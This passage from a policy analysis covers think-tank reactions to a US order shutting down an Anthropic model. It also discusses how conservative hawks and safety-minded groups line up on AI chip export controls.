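Other institutes shared his dislike of the process, but not all of them wanted a new regulator. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* contrasts the order with the voluntary reviews that President Trump had announced ten days earlier, and calls for legislation that would also bind later administrations. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government can now switch off a model whenever someone finds a flaw in it. CEPA, which studies relations between Europe and the United States, said the order had hurt the people who defend computer networks, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Journalists also sought comment from CSET, including from Hanna Dohmen for an article in The Verge, which CSET noted in *Anthropic got hit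 by export rules nobody understands* (2026).

The episode exposed a risk in the national-security approach to AI. For years, analysts had told Washington to treat advanced AI as a strategic technology and control it through export law, partly because that law already existed and could work quickly. Those same qualities let one department shut down an American product over a weekend. Published chip limits at least give companies a number to plan around, whereas the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger it was meant to address.

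### Hawks, "doomers" and "safetyists"

Opponents of export controls often describe supporters of the controls as part of the safety camp. In September 2025, Nvidia said the diffusion framework was based on "doomer science fiction". When Huang resigned in November 2026 during the Megaspeed scandal, Sacks presented the resignation as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to Rhodium Group. Five months earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of caring too little about safety.

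The label fits some of the people it is aimed at. Anthropic supports strict controls partly because it thinks AI that improves itself could be dangerous. It argues that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Open Philanthropy paid for CNAS's research on smuggling, and Erich Grunewald's institute grew out of effective altruism.

Effective altruism does not explain why conservative hawks support chip controls. David Feith, at the Hudson Institute, judges the controls by how far Nvidia's chips are ahead of Huawei's. At the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank known for defending free markets, Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". They want the United States to win the AI race and protect its prosperity.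 Both institutes have long drawn their support from conservative foundations, businesses and individual donors, and neither has to believe that AI could go rogue to object to selling advanced chips to a military rival. The remote-access rule came from Trump's Treasury and National Security Council, which are not part of the effective altruism movement either.

Security analysts do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of controls. At CSIS, Harding wants closer scrutiny of chip sales, while Wessner stresses the limits of restricting them. CNAS's analysts oppose selling the H200 to China but want to sell more chips to allies. The diffusion framework would have capped chip sales to many friendly countries.

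Anthropic and the hawks at Hudson and AEI can support the same chip controls as long as the controls apply only to China. They would disagree much more if Washington used its lead over China to slow down American developers, as Anthropic has proposed, because hawks who want to win the race have little reason to give up any of that lead.
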